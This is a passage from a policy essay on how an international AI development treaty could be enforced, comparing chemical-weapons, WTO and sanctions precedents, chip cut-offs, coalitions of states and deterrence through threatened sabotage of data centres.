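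Wasil reaches a similar view partly by looking at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action at the Security Council. When the United States accused Russia itself of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, the organisation did not officially investigate. Wasil concludes that powerful governments decide whether anyone enforces a treaty, and that compliance will depend on relations between them. He would therefore use an AI agreement to gain time for safety research, not to prevent advanced AI permanently. The Iran deal held for about three and a half years, which would be a useful delay in a field that changes as fast as AI, but he admits that nobody knows how long the research would take.

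### Penalties that do not need the Council

An AI treaty could include **automatic penalties**, as the World Trade Organization's rules do. Since 1995 a WTO ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, and the winner may then retaliate with tariffs in proportion to its loss. But the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. A losing government can now stall a ruling by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the case. Russia and China have also blocked appointments to obstruct the Iran sanctions committee. An AI treaty should therefore keep officials in their posts until members agree on successors, and name a neutral body to fill any post that stays empty.

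Unlike tariffs, retaliation in kind can add to the danger. If China secretly carried out a forbidden training run, the obvious proportionate response would be to let the United States do one of the same size. That would remove China's advantage but create a second dangerous model.

**Withholding chips** would hurt a state that depends on imports, but slowly. Suppose suppliers cut off a state that owns the 25,700 chips of the earlier example, and a tenth of its chips fail each year. After three years it would still have about 18,700. If it kept up with published methods, and the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, it could match the result of the original 90-day run in under five days. A cut-off would therefore keep the state from catching up with the leaders, but not from repeating what they had done three years earlier.

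The threat is also useless against a state that already cannot buy the goods. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China since 2023, and American rules also restrict sales of the best chips. Washington would have to relax those controls before it could threaten to restore them. Suppliers such as the Netherlands and Taiwan could not easily use the same threat against the United States, because they rely on it for their defence.

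**Joint action by a few states** usually follows when the Council is deadlocked. After Russia vetoed the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, 11 governments set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. The United States now plans something similar for Iran, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), but JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that the US ambassador did not say how the body would work. Such groups can publish evidence and coordinate their own sanctions, but they can't bind anyone else. For AI, Wasil mentions Chips for Peace, a proposal under which the United States and its allies would regulate their own developers, share AI's benefits and control exports. The allies could start without the Council, but China would regard them as a rival bloc, which would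 make a later agreement with China harder.

All three penalties would work best against middle-sized countries that import chips. Against the United States or China, the main deterrent would be the other's reaction, which could include force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival powers would deter each other from seeking dominance in AI by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres. A large data centre is much easier to bomb than Iran's buried plant at Fordow, but bombing would not destroy copies of a finished model.

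If governments expect such attacks, they will hesitate, as Iran now does, to give inspectors floor plans and lists of equipment. India and Pakistan have dealt with a version of this problem by agreeing in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. An AI treaty could likewise forbid attacks, including cyberattacks, on any data centre that admits inspectors, which would give governments a reason to declare their sites.
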